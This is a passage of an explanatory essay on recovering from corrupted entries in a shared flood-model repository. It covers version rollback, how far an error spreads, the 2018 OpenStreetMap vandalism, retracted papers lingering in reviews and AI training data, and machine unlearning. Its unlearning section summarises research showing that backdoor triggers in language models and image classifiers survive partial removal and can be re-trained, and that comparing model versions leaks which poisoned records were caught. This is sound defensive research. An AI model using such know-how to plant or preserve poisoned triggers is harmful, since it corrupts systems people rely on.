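The official's call may come too late. Suppose the hydrologist says the flood probability should be 12%, and somebody changed it to 11% ten days ago. Correcting the figure takes a minute, but by now other models have imported the false one, towns have saved copies, and some councils have voted. The repository's operators have to freeze the model, restore a sound version, trace everything that used the false one, warn its users, help them reopen their decisions, and check the contributor's other work.

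### Freezing and restoring the model

Freezing a model means blocking edits and stopping downloads of the suspect version. The operators should keep that version and its logs as evidence. They can serve the last reviewed version in its place, with a notice, so that the towns' software keeps working. Serving the reviewed version also limits what an attacker can gain by falsely reporting a sound model.

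The version just before the change may also be corrupted, since whoever lowered the probability ten days ago may have altered the barrier's effectiveness a month earlier. The operators should therefore go back to the last version that a reviewer checked against the evidence, then reapply the legitimate changes made since. They also have to find out how the false figure got in, because if it came from a tampered gauge file, the next automatic run will produce 11% again.

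### How many decisions a corruption reaches

Suppose consumers make 200 decisions a day with the model, 140 using the live version and 60 using saved copies. Owners refresh each copy every 30 days, and the refresh dates are spread evenly. The corruption lasts ten days.

The live version accounts for 140 × 10 = 1,400 affected decisions. Over the ten days, a third of the copies refresh and pick up the false figure, and each keeps it for 30 days. The copies therefore account for

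60 × 1/3 × 30 = 600.

While the corruption lasts, the share of copies with the false figure rises from zero to a third, averaging one sixth, so only 60 × 1/6 × 10 = 100 of the 600 decisions are made in that period. The other 500 are made after the repair, some of them almost 30 days later. Operators who closed the case on the day of the repair would miss those 500, a quarter of the 2,000 affected decisions.

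| Copies refresh every | Decisions from corrupted copies | Of these, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 600 | 30 |
| 7 days | 600 | 210 |
| 30 days | 600 | 500 |
| 90 days | 600 | 567 |

Refreshing copies more often doesn't reduce the total number of decisions affected, because more copies pick up the false figure, although each keeps it for less time. Finding the corruption a day sooner would prevent 200 affected decisions. If warnings led 90% of the copies' owners to replace them on the day of the repair, the number of affected decisions after the repair would fall from 500 to 50.

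If the owners of the copies had accepted only versions that were at least 14 days old and that nobody had withdrawn, none of the copies would have picked up this corruption. This waiting period would also delay honest corrections by two weeks.

Most of the 2,000 decisions may still have been right. The change from 12% to 11% matters only to towns whose break-even point lies between the two. If one town in twenty falls in that range, about 100 decisions need reopening. Software can find them by rerunning each saved decision with the correct figure, provided the towns recorded which version they used.

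### The vandalism that came back after twenty days

On 10 August 2018, a vandal gave New York City an antisemitic name on OpenStreetMap. Volunteers fixed the map within two hours and blocked the account, according to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018). On 30 August the name appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and other services, which all used maps from Mapbox, a company that combines OpenStreetMap with more than 130 other data sets. Time reported that Snapchat had to ask Mapbox to correct the map.

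The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) explains the delay. Mapbox's review system flagged the edit on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake, and it reached the public map two weeks later. OpenStreetMap's volunteers had removed the name six days before that review. If Mapbox had compared the edit with the current OpenStreetMap at the review or just before publication, it would have found the name gone. A waiting period therefore works only if someone checks the source again at the end.

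Mapbox took several of the steps above. According to Gundersen in *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the company corrected the map 57 minutes after a customer reported the name, locked its update system during an audit, and confirmed that the vandal's other edits had not got through. The name was live for four hours, about three of them before the report. Gundersen warned that some phones might still show it from saved map data.

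Corrections can also be slow to spread. *Anatomy of a revert on the servers* (pnorman, 2026) found that when a volunteer reversed a bad import into OpenStreetMap in June 2026, the volume of changes left two of the project's own map servers 12 and 23 minutes behind. Companies that review changes before accepting them can fall much further behind. Facebook's *MaRS* warns that the company's reviewed copy of the map will diverge from the original, which receives up to 5 million changes a day, unless reviewers keep up. A repository should therefore send withdrawals separately from ordinary updates, so that consumers can act on them first.

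### Withdrawn papers and datasets that stay in use

Scientific journals have long retracted papers by publishing notices, but a notice does not remove a paper's results from other people's analyses.

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,330 retracted medical trials into 847 systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies. It then recalculated 3,902 of the pooled results without the retracted trials. Removing these trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the results and changed statistical significance in 16.0%. Reversals were more common when a result pooled fewer studies. Sixty-eight reviews with distorted conclusions had informed 157 clinical guidelines.

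For this tracing, Xu and colleagues searched 82,398 citations, and 60 trained students extracted the data. A repository with complete lineage records could produce the same list with a database query. Few reviewers do this work unprompted, and review teams corrected only 5% of systematic reviews after a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

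Retracted work also ends up in AI training data. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) estimated that one public collection of scientific papers contains about 12,200 retracted ones and doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. In a separate random sample of retracted papers, 53% were cited by work published at least a year after the retraction. Some of those citations may be criticism, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were misled.

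Withdrawn datasets also stay in use. Months after the owners of three large image collections withdrew them, published papers had used them hundreds of times, according to research described in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls such collections "zombie datasets" and notes that they can survive inside other datasets. One reason people keep using them is that withdrawal notices are scattered across news articles, conference papers and laboratory websites, as *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found, so a researcher may never see one.

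### A notice that people and programs can act on

On Wikipedia, a program called RetractionBot adds a warning wherever a retracted paper is cited. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) describes how editors then remove the citation or add a note about the retraction. A repository could similarly attach a warning to every model that imports a false estimate, as well as to the estimate's own page.

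AI agents need the warning too, because they can't be relied on to detect a withdrawal without it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on 161 well-known retracted articles, without online search. Each model wrongly classified more than 80% of the articles as not retracted.

A notice should probably include the replacement as well as the warning, since simply marking a search result as unreliable had little effect on agents in the earlier experiments. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the right one in at least 99% of cases, though this was an easy test because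 the labels identified the correction. For the flood model, the notice would give the false version's hash and the dates when it was live, and state that 12% replaces 11%.

### Reopening decisions and checking the contributor

The operators should first contact the towns whose recommendation is reversed by the corrected figure and that can still act on the change. A council that hasn't signed the road contract can stop, and one that has may be able to cancel for a fee. A town that is already committed could rent temporary barriers for the winter. Towns whose recommendation stays the same need only a short message saying so.

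How far to look into the contributor's other work depends on what went wrong. If someone stole the hydrologist's account, the operators should examine every change since the theft and return the account to its owner. If the hydrologist lied, they should examine everything, including other people's models that the hydrologist approved. If it was an honest mistake, they should still check the hydrologist's other work, because someone who misread a gauge file may have used it in several models. In each case, the operators should start with widely imported models and those where a small error could change a decision. They shouldn't simply delete all of a contributor's work, because what remains may have old flaws, as the last version of xz without Jia Tan's changes did.

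### Removing poison from a trained model

If a learned flood simulator was trained on false records, no single number in the model can be corrected to undo their effect. Retraining without those records removes it, but can be expensive. Machine unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only when the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. A model that has stopped giving the bad answer may still contain what it learned from the false records.

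Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested seven methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They gave each method a full list of the poisoned records and allowed it a tenth of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison. In one test, poisoning had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. The best method raised it to 87.7%, but retraining from scratch with the same computing reached 89.2%. Two methods reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The researchers suspect that poison shifts a model further than ordinary records do, so undoing it takes more work.

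Results are better for some attacks. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) recovered an average of 85% of the original behaviour in models that summarise text, using a quarter to a sixth of the resources needed for retraining. Against attackers who tried to evade the defence, it recovered 78% to 82%. For hidden triggers in language models, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) cut the success rate of five attacks to about 5% or less, once the defenders had worked out the trigger. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success in undoing corruption varied greatly with the type of attack.

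Operators will rarely know about all the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set and identified 80% of the manipulated records, but even retraining failed to remove the effect. The experiments on language models suggest that the missed records can be enough on their own. If an attacker plants 1,250 documents and the operators find 1,000, the remaining 250 are enough to train the trigger into the model again.

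A repair can also look complete when it isn't. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in image classifiers and assumed that the defender had found 10% of the poisoned images. Retraining without those images left the triggers working 76% to 100% of the time. Editing a single layer, the last or a middle one, cut that to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the earlier layers still held the trigger. After an edit to the last layer, one further training step on 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones raised the success rate back to 76% to 100%. After an edit to a middle layer, this took five steps. A repository that edited its simulator and then resumed routine updates could also restore the trigger, because most of the poison would still be in its data.

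Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that no test of a model's outputs can show that the data's influence is gone. Thota and Nilizadeh's recovery rates therefore call for caution, because they are based on how the repaired models behave.

Models calculated by exact formulas are much easier to repair. If a model averages four maize studies at 10% and a false one at 20%, the operators can subtract the false study from the total and divide by four. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended this idea to image classifiers with several stages, and the result matched full retraining, apart from rounding, in all 2,400 deletion requests. The version built entirely from formulas was only 49% accurate on a standard image test, so this method won't replace learned simulators. By comparing the model before and after a deletion, an outsider could also usually tell which records had been removed, and an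 attacker could use this to learn which false records the operators had caught.

For learned simulators, the operators should keep the training data sorted by contributor and save a copy of the model before each large addition. The voting scheme with 50 separately trained simulators would also help, because the operators would have to retrain only one simulator to remove one volunteer's records.

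### The Gaia Network's case for resilience

The Gaia Network's designers are more optimistic about recovery. They propose an append-only store, in which contributors can add entries but nobody can overwrite or erase them. Bad models would add noise without destroying sound knowledge. Agents could go back through the record, give bad models less weight and good ones more, and undo what they had learned from a false source. As the network became more accurate, filtering would take less effort relative to the value of what it protected, which would attract more contributors. The designers conclude that more numerous and varied erroneous models would make the network more robust, much as exposure to threats strengthens an immune system.

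The operators have a strong reason to keep old entries, since they could not restore the 12% without them. Reversing a Bayesian update also works in simple cases. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that building upstream raises the flood risk. It then reads a false study whose result is four times as likely if building has no effect as if it raises the risk, so it lowers that chance to 20%. If the agent later rejects the study, it multiplies the odds by four and returns to 50%. This does not affect anything it learned from other studies in the meantime.

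The designers concede that this fails if an agent has set a probability to zero or one. Multiplying odds of zero by four still gives zero, as would any later evidence. They add that an overly rigid model can have the same effect unintentionally. For example, a flood model with no link between upstream building and flooding treats that link as impossible. An older version might still have the link, but someone would have to suspect the problem and go back to that version.

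Undoing the corruption also requires a list of everything that depended on the false study. If three later researchers started from the pooled estimate while it included the false study, removing the study would leave its influence in all their results. The researchers would have to recalculate their results themselves, because the network doesn't hold their data.

Someone also has to decide which entries are bad. The designers would leave this to trust models, which might use a source's past behaviour to estimate how likely its dataset is to be false. But contributors would add these models to the network like any others, so an attacker could corrupt them too. A trust model that gave less weight to volunteers' river gauges could lower the flood estimate without altering any readings. Starting from a few accounts that the operators trust would limit this, but it would also give power to whoever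 chose those accounts. The designers acknowledge that they did not fully build or validate their trust models, so this part of the argument is untested.

The comparison with an immune system holds only for attacks that somebody detects. Models confirmed to be poisoned can help train a filter, but attackers also learn from the ones that get through. If a filter catches 98% of 10,000 bad models, 200 get in. With 100,000 bad models, it would have to catch 99.8% to keep the number at 200. As more decisions came to depend on the network, it would also attract more determined attackers.

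Scientific publishing is much like an append-only store, because retracted papers usually remain available and journals add notices to them. Yet most of the reviews affected by retractions were never corrected. The Gaia Network could do better by recalculating dependent models automatically, but then a false withdrawal of a sound model would spread as quickly as a justified one.

Changing a model's weight also can't undo what people have already done because of it. A town that believed the lower flood estimate may have closed its river gauge, and nobody can recover the readings it would have taken. The town's council can vote on the barrier again once the estimate is back at 12%, but if the river floods before the barrier is built, the town will still suffer 18 million in damage it could have prevented.
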